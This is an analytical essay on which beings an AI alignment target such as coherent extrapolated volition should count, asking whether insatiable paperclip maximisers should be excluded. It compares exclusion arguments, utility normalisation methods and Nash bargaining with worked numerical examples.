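One commenter on the Arbital article doubts that any population stands out in this way. Alice might want equal weight for every living person, Bob for every creature whose wishes we can extrapolate, and Dennis for every human who ever lived. Carol, who is rich, might prefer weights based on present influence. Evelyn, who has many children, might want to count future generations. The commenter also finds equal weights an odd way to prevent conflict among researchers, investors and regulators, because almost all of them would lose much of their influence.

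This seems right about the number of alternatives, but "all living humans" is simpler than most of them. More importantly for maximisers, none of Arbital's reasons for choosing this population concerns how much an agent wants. The population excludes a paperclip maximiser for much the same reasons as it excludes a whale, but includes any living human who has the maximiser's wishes.

### Because the target concerns human individuals

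The shortest argument for leaving out insatiable maximisers relies on the definition of the target. The target is what human individuals would want on reflection, and a paperclip maximiser is not a human individual, so its wishes are not part of the target.

This is valid, but it leaves open why the target should concern humans. Yudkowsky answers that everything we care about, including fairness to other beings, comes from human minds, so we have nothing else to consult when we ask what an AI should value. That explains why designers would start with human judgement, but some humans judge that other agents deserve a say.

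Carlsmith (2024) makes this objection directly in *Being nicer than Clippy*. If AI systems that matter morally and are at least as intelligent as we are already share the world with us, then leaving them out "because they're not humans" is speciesism, a prejudice in favour of one's own species. The definition also doesn't exclude humans who want the same things. Carlsmith imagines a sect of kind, law-abiding people whose main wish is to spend their own money on making paperclips, and CEV would count all of them.

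### Because humans are the coalition that decides

Another argument treats a place in the population as part of a bargain. People need each other's cooperation to build a powerful AI without fighting over it, and they secure that cooperation by giving each other a say in the AI's aims. They don't need the cooperation of an agent that has no power over the project, so they have no reason to give that agent a say.

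One reader of *Moral Alignment*, a forum post about extending an AI's concern beyond humans, makes this argument about animals. The reader writes that humans are a natural coalition because they ultimately control what future AI systems will care about. Each human would ideally choose an AI that follows only that person's values, but they have to share control to reach agreement. The reader insists that this has nothing to do with moral status, and that animals will do well without votes if voters care about them.

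The argument avoids deciding which minds matter, but it has trouble justifying the equal votes that CEV requires. Another reader points out that a real bargain would give far more weight to heads of state and the employees of AI companies. Defenders of equality reply that a complicated formula would invite endless haggling. Vegans would ask to include animals, ancestor worshippers would ask to include the dead, each group would withhold its support unless its demand was met, and the powerful would win when talks collapsed. That is a good reason to prefer a simple rule, but the powerful might still reject one.

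Infants are a harder case for the bargain because nobody needs their cooperation, and Arbital includes them mostly out of decency. But if decency is a reason to include powerless humans, the bargain isn't the whole justification, and the bargain's defenders need some other reason to include only humans.

The argument also depends on the maximiser staying weak. Carlsmith suggests that humans and AI systems with different values may have comparable power at some stages on the way to very advanced AI. People might then need an AI's cooperation and have to offer it something in return. Carlsmith adds, in a footnote to *Being nicer than Clippy*, that game theory works whether or not the other agent is conscious. The coalition argument would then support including a powerful paperclip maximiser, and would always support including a rich and influential human who wanted every galaxy.

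### Because a maximiser can never be satisfied

The word "insatiable" suggests a further argument for leaving maximisers out, though none of these writers states it. We count people's preferences in order to satisfy them, and no amount of resources will ever satisfy a maximiser, so counting its preferences achieves nothing.

Partial satisfaction still has value to the maximiser, since ten units give it a tenth of the value it would get from all 100. If the nine satiable people start with equal shares and each gives the maximiser a ninth of a unit, their combined utility falls by about 0.000016, while the maximiser gains one per cent of its maximum utility. If the purpose is to give agents more of what they want, the last units we give to satiable people achieve almost nothing.

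The argument works better for an agent with an all-or-nothing preference, because 99 units are useless to it. Even then, we could give it a 10% chance of the entire stock, which it would value a tenth as much as the stock itself. The other nine would have good reason to refuse a 10% chance of getting nothing, but their reason would be the risk to themselves, not that the offer was useless to the agent.

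Requiring a good target to leave everybody content would not justify leaving out only the maximiser. The maximiser would always want more, but so would the other nine agents, if only slightly. If being content means wanting nothing further, we would have to leave out all ten. If it means having most of what one could get, a maximiser that received 90 units would count as content.

### Because a maximiser may have no welfare

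If we count preferences because satisfying them benefits someone, an agent with no welfare has no claim to be counted. A paperclip maximiser may have no welfare, so it may have no claim. The designers have to decide whether to leave it out while they are uncertain whether it has welfare.

Carlsmith is unusually willing to extend respect to agents that feel nothing. Our idea of consciousness might turn out to be as confused as phlogiston, the substance that chemists once thought escaped from burning things. Aliens with slightly different minds might also decide that humans lack something essential, and we would hardly accept that as a reason to deny us basic rights. Some line is still needed to exclude things like thermostats. Carlsmith tentatively suggests drawing it based on how sophisticated an agent is and whether we could have cooperated with it in other circumstances.

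These reasons for caution about mistreating a machine seem weaker as reasons to let its wishes shape how galaxies are used, since we can refrain from torturing something without giving it a vote.

Reducing the maximiser's weight to reflect our doubts would not remove the problem. Suppose the designers give it a 1% chance of having welfare and count its utility at 1% of its original weight. Maximising the total then gives each of the nine people 4.6 units and the maximiser the other 58.6. So the argument works only if we are close to certain that the maximiser has no welfare, or if we adopt a rule that ignores small chances. It also gives no reason to exclude a maximiser that does have feelings, and Carlsmith points out that the usual story of a paperclip maximiser destroying humanity doesn't require the machine to be unconscious.

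### Because one member could capture the result

People accept a rule for combining preferences because they expect to get something from it. If counting one member means that everyone else gets nothing, the rule is useless to the others, so they should leave that member out.

Yudkowsky added a note about a related danger to the Arbital article in 2023, crediting Thomas Cederborg with the point. The danger arises in Nick Bostrom's idea of a parliament whose delegates bargain over what to do, knowing that if the talks fail, one of them will be chosen at random as dictator. Suppose 1% of the population sincerely wants to create hell for everyone else, and hell is 100 times as bad as heaven is good. A 1% chance of hell then slightly outweighs a 99% chance of heaven, so this group could demand control of all the resources in exchange for doing no harm.

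Yudkowsky concluded that bargaining should not start from a random dictator, but not that the 1% should lose their places. The capture argument doesn't justify excluding the maximiser either, because the designers could instead replace the rule that one member can capture. Exclusion follows only if every rule that resists capture is worse in some other way, and the candidates include rescaling, bargaining and separate shares. The argument does establish that if the designers include the maximiser and use the plain sum on the original scale, they can't expect anybody else to benefit.

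It also matters whether capture means taking most of the stock or leaving the others much worse off. Suppose we replace the maximiser with an agent whose utility is log(1+x) and, to simplify the arithmetic, drop one of the nine satiable people. The plain sum gives the logarithmic agent about 66 of the 100 units, but each of the other eight people still has 4.2 units and 98.5% of the utility they could ever have. A good version of the argument would therefore exclude an agent based on how much its inclusion reduces the others' utility, not on how much it receives. That reduction depends on the scale and the rule as well as the agent.

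### Kinds of being and kinds of preference

Two test cases help separate the five arguments. One is an insatiable human, whether or not any exist. The other is a modest AI that has feelings and needs only a few units to get almost everything it wants.

| Reason for exclusion | What it excludes | Insatiable human | Modest AI with feelings |
|---|---|---|---|
| The target concerns humans | A kind of being | Counted | Left out |
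| Humans are the coalition that decides | Beings without power over the project | Counted | Left out unless people need its cooperation |
| A maximiser can never be satisfied | A kind of preference | Left out | Counted |
| A maximiser may have no welfare | A kind of being | Counted | Counted |
| One member could capture the result | A kind of preference, under certain rules | Left out | Counted |

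The arguments about humanity, power and welfare give no grounds for excluding an insatiable human. Only the arguments about satisfaction and capture do, and the argument about satisfaction fails. So anyone who wants to exclude maximisers for being insatiable has to rely on the argument about capture, and has to apply it to people as well as machines. Where to set the threshold for exclusion is a separate problem.

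Combining the arguments doesn't avoid this choice. A designer might exclude paperclip maximisers for being machines and say nothing about insatiable people, but then the target is safe from capture only if no such people exist. Even then, the excluded machine could capture the result if a satiable member cared about the machine strongly enough. If one of the nine gained a full unit of utility for every unit the machine held, the sum would again include the machine's preference at full weight.

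### Excluding people who would ignore everyone else

Arbital describes one way to exclude humans because of what they want, in response to what it calls the "selfish bastards" problem. If 90% of humanity, even after extrapolation, would be happy to create artificial people and hurt them, the AI's sponsors would regret having given everyone a vote.

Under the suggested remedy, the AI first works out what all existing humans would want. The extrapolated volition of the project's contributors may approve or reject the result but not edit it. If it rejects the result, the AI tries again, leaving out any decision process that, given unchecked power, would neither consult other people's volitions nor care about their welfare. If the contributors' extrapolated volition rejects the second result too, the AI shuts down safely.

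Arbital describes this exclusion as poetic justice, since people who think it acceptable to disregard others can hardly complain about being disregarded themselves. The filter can also remove part of a person's extrapolated decision-making and keep the rest, so it need not exclude anyone completely.

The same filter would exclude agents for being indifferent to others, whether or not they are insatiable. A paperclip maximiser with unchecked power would certainly ignore everyone else, so it would fail. But the example assumed that none of the ten agents cares about the others and that all of them always want more, so any of the ten would take the whole stock if it could. Applied strictly, the filter would leave nobody in the population. The members of Carlsmith's paperclip sect would pass because they respect other people, even though they want as many paperclips as their resources allow.

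The filter still has a better moral basis than the capture argument, because it removes people for a disposition they could recognise as unfair. The capture argument would exclude an insatiable person, who may be considerate, merely because the rule would give them too much.

### Whether any line is arbitrary

In *CEV*, a utilitarian critique of the proposal, Tomasik calls the choice of which minds to include "totally arbitrary". He asks why it should cover only humans, and not animals, the dead or people who might have been born, and also asks, "Why not paperclip maximizers?" Wherever the programmers draw the line, they have already put their own values into the process. The method of extrapolation could add more arbitrariness, because human intuitions are a jumble and small choices about which ones to emphasise might change the outcome drastically.

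A reader of the critique replies that a proposal can be incompletely specified without being completely arbitrary. CEV rules out some possible targets, and the reader thinks the ones it allows are better as a class than any alternative. This is a fair point, but Tomasik is right that no neutral population exists. Counting everything that has preferences would also be a controversial moral choice, and under the plain sum it could mean turning everything into paperclips.

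Tomasik objects that the line is arbitrary but doesn't recommend including maximisers. Tomasik would prefer a reasonable extrapolation of Tomasik's own values, and would also draw the line more tightly, to exclude people who would spread life through the universe regardless of suffering or who believe that sinful children should burn forever. In a later note, Tomasik became more sympathetic to compromise, describing cooperation as accepting less than everything to avoid ending up with nothing.

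The same reader gives a practical reason not to exclude people for their values. Once the programmers exclude some people's values, it matters who builds the AI first, because that group will decide whose values qualify. Careful deliberation could then turn into a race, and the reader thinks the risk of mistakes in such a race far outweighs almost any slight difference in values.

This is a serious problem for the capture argument, which works only by excluding a kind of preference. People who suspected that their own preferences would be excluded would have strong reason to oppose the project or start their own. A paperclip maximiser that doesn't exist yet can't do either, so excluding it is much less risky. However, if satisfying one human's wishes would leave everyone else with nothing, the difference in values isn't slight, and the others might also race to prevent that person from being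 counted.

### Sentient beings outside the human population

Moret argues for a wider population in *Taking Into Account Sentient Non-Humans in AI Ambitious Value Learning* (2023). The proposal, Sentientist Coherent Extrapolated Volition, would count all present and future beings that can feel, including animals and digital minds. Anything with a non-negligible chance of being sentient would qualify.

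Moret's main argument is an analogy with an AI that extrapolates only the volition of its company's chief executive, or only the volitions of men. After enough reflection, the executive or the men might come to care equally about everyone else. Most of us would still reject both plans, because the people left out would depend entirely on that happening. Animals and digital minds are in the same position under CEV. Factory farming makes their position look worse, since it shows how much suffering humans will cause for what Moret considers the trivial benefit of taste.

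An AI that followed human wishes might cause suffering on an enormous scale by spreading wild animals to other planets or running detailed simulations containing minds that suffer. Moret argues that if those minds had a say as soon as they existed, their overwhelming wish to stop suffering would almost certainly prevent this.

Moret also answers Arbital's reasons for counting only humans. The possibility that animals don't matter is a poor reason to leave them out, because we should take care whenever we might seriously harm someone. Simplicity isn't decisive either, since extrapolating a single person would be simpler still. And if it would be unfair to ignore humans because they can't influence the project, it is unfair to ignore other sentient beings for the same reason.

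These are strong objections to a boundary around the human species, but they don't show that maximisers should be counted. The case for including animals rests on the harm they could suffer. Moret's population would also exclude a paperclip maximiser without feelings. If the maximiser had feelings, it would be included, and Moret's confidence that a strong desire to avoid suffering would prevail would be harder to justify, because when utilities are simply added, the maximiser's utility can outweigh any fixed amount of suffering if the stock is large enough.

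Moret does consider one way new minds could take over. An AI that tried to satisfy everyone who would exist after its actions could create vast numbers of digital minds with very simple wishes and then satisfy those wishes. To prevent this, Moret would have the AI act at each moment only for the beings that already exist. With their volitions extrapolated, those beings would know that any new minds would get a say, and could refuse to create minds that would outweigh them.

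This protects the population less well from its own members than from outsiders. A maximiser already in the population would gladly create more maximisers, and the other members would have to outweigh it. Commenters on Tomasik's critique discuss a similar case, a "clone utility monster" that gains influence by copying itself faster than everyone else. One suggests that a result extrapolated before the copying began could give clones less weight or prohibit cloning. That might work only if the would-be cloner didn't already dominate the result.

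Moret admits that wider inclusion might not be best in practice. An AI designed to value digital minds might create huge numbers of them and fail to recognise their suffering, or an error might make the AI pursue the opposite of what they want. Trying to include all sentient beings could also provoke a backlash from people who prefer CEV, which could leave animals worse off than before.

Defenders of CEV can reply that humanity's extrapolated volition could widen the population later. Carlsmith gives an example of how waiting can fail. Your mother is drowning, and you can either save her or ask a genie what you ought to do. The genie may correctly answer that you should have saved her, but only after she has drowned. Carlsmith is discussing seizing power in order to find out whether seizing it was right, but the answer could also come too late for minds that would suffer while humanity reflected.

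This argument applies less to a paperclip maximiser. Most of the galaxies would still be there after a delay, and designers who started with a narrow population could add the maximiser later. If they started by counting it at full strength, it would oppose any attempt to reduce its influence, and under the plain sum it would win. It is therefore safer to start by leaving out agents that could capture the result, provided that nobody harms them in the meantime.

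### What decency requires

Carlsmith objects more broadly that the literature on dangerous AI too easily treats agents with different values as enemies. Killing people and taking their property is an attack, which justifies self-defence, but wanting to use one's own resources differently is not. Carlsmith compares the paperclip sect with people who collect stamps, listen to noise music or watch bad television. A liberal society lets them all do as they like in their own homes, within limits, even though somebody else might put their resources to better use.

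If "their values are different from ours" were a reason to leave out AI systems, it would be a reason to leave out many humans too. Programmers who followed that reasoning to its conclusion would count only themselves. Carlsmith therefore thinks the extrapolated population should plausibly include AI systems with different values, if they matter morally and already live among us.

Carlsmith would not extend this tolerance to agents that want to murder everyone, torture others in private or own suffering slaves. The question is most difficult when a maximiser gains power peacefully. Suppose the paperclip sect becomes the most powerful group on Earth by working hard and obeying every law. Everyone else keeps a home and garden that are enormous by today's standards, and almost all the other resources in the universe become paperclips. Carlsmith thinks this would be a "catastrophic waste of potential",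 but a very different kind of wrong from killing people and taking what they have, and more like two countries racing to settle empty land.

So decency towards the maximiser doesn't require counting its preferences at full strength. Carlsmith's list of what we owe such agents includes not killing or enslaving them, treating them with respect, and helping them on their own terms when this takes little from us. A target could include most of that without counting the maximiser in its population. Even help that takes little from us might be generous. If each of the nine people gave up 1.1 of their 11.1 units, their utility would fall from 0.99998 to 0.99995, and the maximiser would have ten units.

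But the maximiser would receive those units as a gift. If the nine people, once their volitions were extrapolated, turned out to be indifferent to paperclips or to find them slightly distasteful, it would get nothing and have no say. Moret objects to leaving animals in that position because of what they might suffer. For a maximiser that feels nothing, the objection has to be that an agent's wishes deserve some weight even when nobody else shares them and nobody is worse off if we ignore them. Carlsmith is inclined to accept this. People who aren't will find it much easier to leave out the machine than a human who wants the same thing.

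## Counting everyone on a common scale

Under the plain sum, the maximiser could get anything from all 100 units to none, depending on the scale we chose for its utility. Designers who don't want to exclude anyone could therefore look for a single rule that sets the scale for all ten agents, and apply it before adding up their utilities. The maximiser would still be counted, and its share would no longer depend on how someone happened to write down its preferences.

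### From worst to best

The simplest such rule is range normalisation, which gives each agent's worst available outcome a utility of 0 and its best a utility of 1. If u is any function that represents an agent's preferences, the rescaled function is

(u − u_min) / (u_max − u_min)

where u_min and u_max are the lowest and highest values of u over the available outcomes. Multiplying u by a thousand or adding seven to it leaves the result unchanged.

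In the ten-agent example, the utility functions of the nine satiable people already run from 0 to almost exactly 1. The maximiser's runs from 0 to 100, so it is rescaled to x/100, and each unit the maximiser receives adds 0.01 to total utility. A satiable person with x units gains utility at a rate of e^(−x) per unit, so the total is highest when e^(−x) = 0.01, or x = ln 100, which is about 4.6. Each of the nine then has a utility of 0.99, and the maximiser gets the other 58.6 units. Compared with leaving the maximiser out, the nine each lose about a hundredth of their range.

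The division is more lopsided when the stock is larger. If 8 billion people like the nine share a trillion units with one maximiser, each person gets 27.6 units and the maximiser gets 779 billion, or 78% of the total. Each person is still within a trillionth of the highest utility they could have, though the division looks like capture.

The maximiser would get this much only if nobody minded what it did with its units. Because its whole range counts for no more than one other person's, it would get nothing if turning the trillion units into paperclips made each of the 8 billion other people worse off by more than about one eight-billionth of their range. I think the best feature of range normalisation is that it lets the maximiser have what other people hardly want, but doesn't let it outvote a population that objects even faintly.

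### When there is no best outcome

An agent whose utility equals its resources, x, has no best outcome if resources are unlimited, so its utility has no finite range to rescale. Dividing by a very large number doesn't help. If one unit had a rescaled utility of a millionth, two million units would have a utility of 2, twice the maximum of 1. If one unit had a utility of 0, so would any number of units, and the function would describe an agent that didn't care about resources. Logarithmic utility has the same problem, although an agent with that function is easy to satisfy.

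If the stock is finite, the difficulty disappears, because the maximiser's best outcome is to have all of it. Karni and Weymark (2024), in *Impartiality and Relative Utilitarianism*, assume a finite set of outcomes, so everyone has a best and a worst outcome. The assumption seems reasonable for an AI that can reach only a finite number of stars.

The designers would still have to decide how large the stock might be. Suppose 100 units exist, but the designers measure everyone's range over all the resources that might conceivably turn up. If that total exceeds about 67,000 units, the maximiser's function becomes so flat that it gets none of the 100 units, whereas it would get 58.6 if the designers had estimated the stock correctly. It is hard to see why an agent should lose its claim on existing resources because the designers thought there might be more.

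A wide range does prevent reckless gambles. No agent's utility can then exceed 1, so the ten agents' total can't exceed 10. The one-in-a-billion project that the plain sum favoured is therefore worth at most a hundred-millionth, however large its prize, while dividing the 100 units is worth about 9.

### What relative utilitarianism assumes

Economists call summing range-normalised utilities "relative utilitarianism". In *Relative Utilitarianism*, Dhillon and Mertens (1999) proved that it is the only rule that satisfies weakened versions of Kenneth Arrow's conditions for collective choice. Arrow had shown that his original conditions cannot all hold together, though each looks reasonable.

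They mainly weaken the independence of irrelevant alternatives, which requires a group's ranking of two options to depend only on how the members rank those two. The ranking therefore can't take into account how strongly people feel. We can learn that one traveller prefers Cardiff to Bangkok more strongly than another prefers Bangkok to Cardiff only by asking how both compare those cities with other places. Maskin, in *Borda's Rule and Arrow's Independence Condition*, also considers Arrow's condition too strict because it ignores how strong preferences are.

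Dhillon and Mertens keep the part of the condition that doesn't exclude intensity. In their version, an option is irrelevant only if everybody regards it as equivalent to some lottery over the others. They also assume that it makes no difference which person holds which preferences, and that the group's ranking changes continuously with its members' preferences and responds to them in a very weak sense. The proof needs at least three people and five options, according to *Trying to understand Dhillon & Mertens's characterization of (normalized) range voting* (2010).

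A simpler version of the result makes it easier to see what the assumptions mean for a maximiser. Börgers and Choo (2017), in *Revealed Relative Utilitarianism*, begin with Harsanyi's theorem, which leaves the weights open. A planner who accepts only Harsanyi's premises can almost ignore somebody for having bad taste, or give extra weight to somebody whose preferences are unusual in order to protect minorities. Börgers and Choo add three conditions:

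- The rate at which the planner trades one person's chances of their best outcome against another's depends only on those two people's preferences. This rules out extra weight for being in a minority.
- The rate stays the same when people change their minds only about options that everyone considers equivalent to lotteries over the rest. If people can have a wide enough variety of preferences, this rules out a discount for bad taste.
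- The planner treats everyone symmetrically, which makes the weights equal.

Designers who accepted all three could not give the maximiser less weight for wanting paperclips. But Börgers and Choo don't argue that anyone should accept them. They describe what a planner's choices would reveal, so their theorem gives us no reason to stop giving bad taste less weight if we think it deserves less.

Karni and Weymark measure how strongly a person prefers one option to another by how much it changes that person's chance of their best outcome. One unit of resources is worth as much to the maximiser as an extra 1% chance of the entire stock. For a satiable person who has nothing, the first unit is worth an extra 63% chance of their best outcome. Their moral claim is that two options are equally good if two people have opposite preferences of equal strength between them and nobody else prefers either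 one. Adding this claim to Harsanyi's premises makes all the weights equal.

### People with more at stake

Giving everyone the same range can seem unfair to people who have more to lose. Suppose one person's outcomes run from agony to bliss, while another person finds every outcome slightly boring and only faintly prefers some to others. Range normalisation gives the difference between their worst and best outcomes the same weight for both. Someone who is completely indifferent has no influence, but the faintest preference would give them as much as anybody else.

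Karni and Weymark accept that their method treats people as having equal capacities for well-being even if their capacities differ. They follow the economist Lionel Robbins, who thought this assumption rested on "ethical principle rather than scientific demonstration". In *Statistical normalization methods in interpersonal and intertheoretic comparisons* (2020), MacAskill, Cotton-Barratt and Ord describe several ways to understand such a principle. We might believe that people's ranges really are equal. We might think some people do have much stronger preferences, but that it would be unfair to let a utility monster dominate everyone else for that reason. Or we might think there is no fact about whose preferences are stronger, and just want an equitable way to reach agreement.

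These replies work better for the maximiser than for the person in agony. If nothing makes it true that the maximiser wants its paperclips more than others want their dinners, it can't complain that we ignored the difference. But most of us believe we can compare severe pain with mild boredom. Suppose one of the nine has 100 times as much at stake as each of the others. Under range normalisation, this person gets the same 4.6 units and falls 1% short of their best outcome, and that 1% matters as much as another person's entire range. Another 4.6 units from the maximiser would remove nearly all of the shortfall, but the rule can't take this person's higher stakes into account.

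Differences in stakes might even out over many decisions. MacAskill and colleagues distinguish narrow normalisation, which rescales utilities separately for each decision, from broad normalisation, which sets one scale for all the decisions that might arise. On a broad scale, a decision can matter a great deal to one person and hardly at all to another.

They also prefer broad normalisation because narrow normalisation can produce cycles. Suppose three people rank three plans A-B-C, B-C-A and C-A-B. If only two plans are available, narrow normalisation gives each person's preferred plan 1 and the other 0, so adding the scores amounts to a majority vote. A then beats B, B beats C, and C beats A. A broad scale prevents this, but it does less for people with more at stake when a single choice of alignment target settles everything, because their other decisions can't make up for it.

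### An odd number of stars

Two of the nine satiable people, Nina and Omar, have the same preferences about resources, but Nina also badly wants the Milky Way to contain an odd number of stars. If nobody can affect the number of stars, the two will behave the same way.

They will not get the same treatment if the designers measure range over every conceivable outcome. Suppose the wish about stars, which nobody can grant, takes up 90% of Nina's range. Her utility from resources is then only 0.1 × (1−e^(−x)), and the allocation with the highest total gives her 2.3 units and Omar 4.6. If the wish takes up 99% of her range, she gets nothing, because her first unit would add no more to the total than it would if the maximiser had it.

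One reply is to count only outcomes that the AI could bring about. If it can't change the number of stars, Nina's wish isn't counted and she gets the same as Omar. If it can easily destroy one star, and nobody objects, Nina gets nearly everything she cares about and it matters less that she has few resources. The reply fails when success is possible but very unlikely. Nina's wish would still fill most of her range, and she would probably get neither her wish nor the resources. The maximiser was in a similar position when the designers overestimated the stock.

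Another option is to set the scale with familiar outcomes. *Fair Utilitarianism* describes the method as assigning 1 to a "good" option and 0 to a "bad" one, usually but not necessarily the best and the worst. If having nothing counts as bad and having five units counts as good, Nina's views about stars no longer affect her scale. But the maximiser's function becomes x/5, and the allocation with the highest total gives each satiable person only 1.6 units and the maximiser 85.5. If the good outcome is a single unit, the maximiser gets about 96. Using familiar outcomes protects people with impossible wishes, but it leaves most of what the maximiser wants out of its scale, so each unit the maximiser receives counts for far more.

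### Demands that leave no room for compromise

Range normalisation uses only the two ends of each person's scale, so it favours people who get no value from amounts in between. If one of the nine got full value from 60 units and none from 59, giving this person 60 units would raise their utility from 0 to 1 and lower the maximiser's by only 0.6, so the sum would rise. Someone who needed 75 units in the same way would get them too, mostly at the maximiser's expense. The maximiser wants all 100 units but gets less than either of these people, because it also gets value from part of the stock.

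MacAskill and colleagues reject range normalisation for a similar reason. They mainly discuss a person who is unsure which moral theory is right, but combining theories raises the same mathematical problem as combining people's preferences. In their example, Sophie gives 99% credence to a form of utilitarianism whose values range from ten billion lives of agony to ten billion happy lives. She gives the other 1% to a theory that absolutely forbids lying. A murderer is at the door, and a lie would save Sophie's family.

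After range normalisation, the lie lowers the score on the absolutist theory by 1, which is the theory's full range. Saving a family of five raises the score on utilitarianism by only five twenty-billionths. The absolutist theory therefore outweighs utilitarianism when Sophie gives it 1% credence, and would still do so at 0.000001%. MacAskill and colleagues think the method gives far too much influence to theories that put almost every option into one of two categories.

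### The case for variance

They prefer variance normalisation, which takes account of all the options. The rescaled function is

(u − μ) / σ

where μ is the average of u over all the options and σ is its standard deviation, the square root of the average squared distance from μ. Every agent's utilities then have a variance of 1. Subtracting μ makes no difference to which option has the highest total, but dividing by σ does.

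The aim is to give everyone an "equal say". To make this precise, MacAskill and colleagues picture each utility function as a point in a space with one dimension per option. Agents that are indifferent between all the options lie on a single line in this space and have no influence. An agent's influence increases with its distance from that line. Distance measured in the ordinary way is proportional to the standard deviation of the agent's utilities, so agents at equal distances have equal variances.

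Other ways of measuring distance lead to other rules. If distance is the largest difference on any one option, the result is range normalisation. If it is the sum of the differences, the rule is to equalise the average distance from the median. MacAskill and colleagues admit that ordinary distance isn't obviously the right kind, though it has the mathematical advantage of treating all directions alike.

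Their other argument is based on voting power. Suppose we give one agent slightly more weight without knowing how the rest of the weight will be divided. The extra weight will sometimes change the decision in that agent's favour. They prove that the expected gain, measured on the rescaled utilities, is the same for every agent only under variance normalisation. If we count how often the decision changes and ignore how much the agent gains, we should equalise the average difference between pairs of options instead. Because both arguments support variance normalisation, they tentatively conclude that it is the best of these methods.

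An average over options depends on which options we include and how heavily we weight them. MacAskill and colleagues suggest weighting them by the probabilities a decision-maker would assign before learning anything. The choice of weights makes a large difference to the ten agents, as the following table shows. In each row, the designers use a different set of options to calculate the variances, then look for the division of the 100 units that gives the highest total.

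| Options used to calculate the variances | Each satiable person | Maximiser |
|---|---|---|
| Ten options, in each of which a different agent gets everything | 4.6 | 58.6 |
| Every possible division, with equal weight | 3.9 | 65.3 |
| Only divisions very close to equal shares | 10 | 10 |

The fair-looking equal shares in the last row result from the designers' choice of options that were already close to equal. When every option gives each agent about ten units, a satiable person's utilities hardly vary, so the rule magnifies their small differences until they matter as much as the maximiser's. Variance normalisation replaces the arbitrary choice of a unit for each agent with an arbitrary choice of weights for the options. That is some progress, since the same weights apply to everyone, but whoever sets them can still decide how much the maximiser gets.

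Gustafsson's *Second Thoughts About My Favourite Theory* raises a further problem for variance normalisation, which is meant to give each moral theory its fair share of influence. The method can recommend a series of choices that is worse in expected value, according to every theory involved, than the opposite choices.

### Bob, who wants exactly one thing

People with extremely concentrated preferences pose a more serious danger. In *A problem shared by many different alignment targets*, Cederborg (2025) imagines an AI that knows perfectly what each of billions of people wants, normalises their utilities by variance and maximises the sum. One of them, Bob, gives one option the highest utility and every other option the lowest. Cederborg argues that Bob would get complete control, even if everyone else considered his option the worst possible outcome.

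Suppose there are N equally weighted options, and Bob's utility is 1 for one of them and 0 for the rest. The average is 1/N and the variance is (1/N) × (1 − 1/N), so when N is large the standard deviation is about 1/√N. Dividing Bob's utilities by the standard deviation puts his preferred option about √N above all the others.

Most people's preferences are much less concentrated. Cederborg gives the example of Steve, whose best outcome is a world where many people lead pleasant lives. Steve would like that world nearly as much if a great many of its details were different. If a person's utilities are spread evenly between worst and best, the standard deviation is the range divided by √12, so after normalisation the range is √12, or about 3.5. Even if Bob's option is that person's worst and the alternative is their best, their preference against Bob's option counts for only about 3.5.

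| Number of options | Height of Bob's option above the rest | People Bob can outvote |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10 | 2 |
| 1 million | 1,000 | 288 |
| 1 trillion | 1 million | about 289,000 |
| 8 × 10^20 | 28 billion | about 8 billion |

The last number of options is easy to exceed. A plan for the world with seventy independent yes-or-no details has more than 10^21 possible versions. Cederborg suggests counting designs for a successor AI in which each person has a delegate with anywhere from 0 to 10^20 votes, and there are far more of these designs. The two related methods, which equalise average differences or average distances from the median, are even more vulnerable. If everyone else's utilities were evenly spread, Bob would need only about 30 to 50 billion options to outvote 8 billion people.

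Cederborg points out that this danger hardly arises when one person is weighing moral theories. They are choosing between a few actions, and it would be surprising if a theory they found plausible favored an outcome because it was bad according to the others. But people do sometimes want to harm each other, and an AI could choose between an enormous number of futures.

Bob is not insatiable, since he has no use for extra resources and his chosen outcome might require very few. If the possible amounts of resources are evenly spread, the maximiser is one of the ordinary people in this calculation, with a range of 3.5. A rule that excluded maximisers would therefore remove one of the people voting against Bob and keep Bob. Anyone who excludes agents because they could capture the result would have to look for concentrated preferences as well as insatiability.

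Range normalisation would stop Bob without excluding anybody. He could add at most 1 to his option's total, so two people who ranked that option last and agreed on a best one would outvote him. The designers could also give Bob's option more weight when they calculate the variance. With 1% of the weight, it would stand only ten standard deviations above the rest. But they would need to know about Bob in advance, and they would be choosing the weights specifically to reduce his influence.

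Probably no one is quite like Bob, either, and small differences from his case matter a lot. Suppose he has ordinary, evenly spread preferences about everything else, but his favourite option is worth a million times as much to him as the whole range of those preferences. With enough options, the ordinary preferences account for almost all of his variance, and he can outvote only about a million people. To outvote 8 billion, he would have to care about his favourite option 8 billion times as much as about everything else. A real fanatic would probably fall well short of that, but a few thousand people could together outvote 8 billion if they agreed on the same option and each cared about it a few million times as much as about anything else.

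## Bargaining with insatiable agents

With either the plain sum or the common scales, the designers must decide how much the maximiser's wants weigh against everybody else's. Negotiators don't have to make that comparison. A buyer and a seller can agree on the price of a house without working out which of them wants the sale more, because each only compares the offer with walking away. The designers could likewise look for a division of the 100 units that all ten agents would accept. The maximiser would stay in the population, and the nine satiable people could refuse any deal that left them with too little.

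To work out what they would accept, we need a disagreement point, the outcome if the talks fail. We assume for now that failure would leave all ten agents with nothing.

### The Nash solution

In 1950 the mathematician John Nash proposed choosing the outcome with the highest product of gains over the disagreement point. For n agents, the product is

(u₁ − d₁) × (u₂ − d₂) × ... × (uₙ − dₙ)

where u₁ is the first agent's utility from the outcome and d₁ is its utility at the disagreement point. The rule considers only outcomes that leave nobody worse off than failure would.

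The units of utility don't affect which division is chosen. If we write the maximiser's function as x/1000 instead of x, the product for every division becomes a thousandth of what it was, so the same division still has the largest product. Adding a constant to an agent's utility raises u and d equally, so the gain doesn't change. Under the plain sum, by contrast, rescaling the maximiser's function could reduce its share from 100 units to none.

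In the example, each of the nine people gets x units and the maximiser gets the other y. Moving a little from the maximiser to one person raises that person's factor in the product at a proportional rate of e^(−x)/(1−e^(−x)) and lowers the maximiser's at a rate of 1/y. The product is highest when these rates are equal, so y = e^x − 1. Since 9x + y = 100, each person gets about 4.15 units, which gives them a utility of 0.98, and the maximiser gets about 62.6. Range normalisation gave almost the same division, with 4.6 units for each person and 58.6 for the maximiser.

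The nine give up even less when there is more to divide. With a million units, each of the nine gets 13.8 and falls short of their best outcome by about one part in a million, while the maximiser gets all but 124 units. If this is a fair bargain, the nine have almost no reason to want the maximiser excluded.

The rule also treats Nina and Omar alike. Nina's hopeless wish for an odd number of stars reduced her share under range normalisation because it took up most of her utility range. In a bargain, her utility from the stars is the same whether or not the talks succeed, so it cancels out of her gain. Her gain is then a tenth of Omar's, but this is only a difference of unit and does not affect the outcome.

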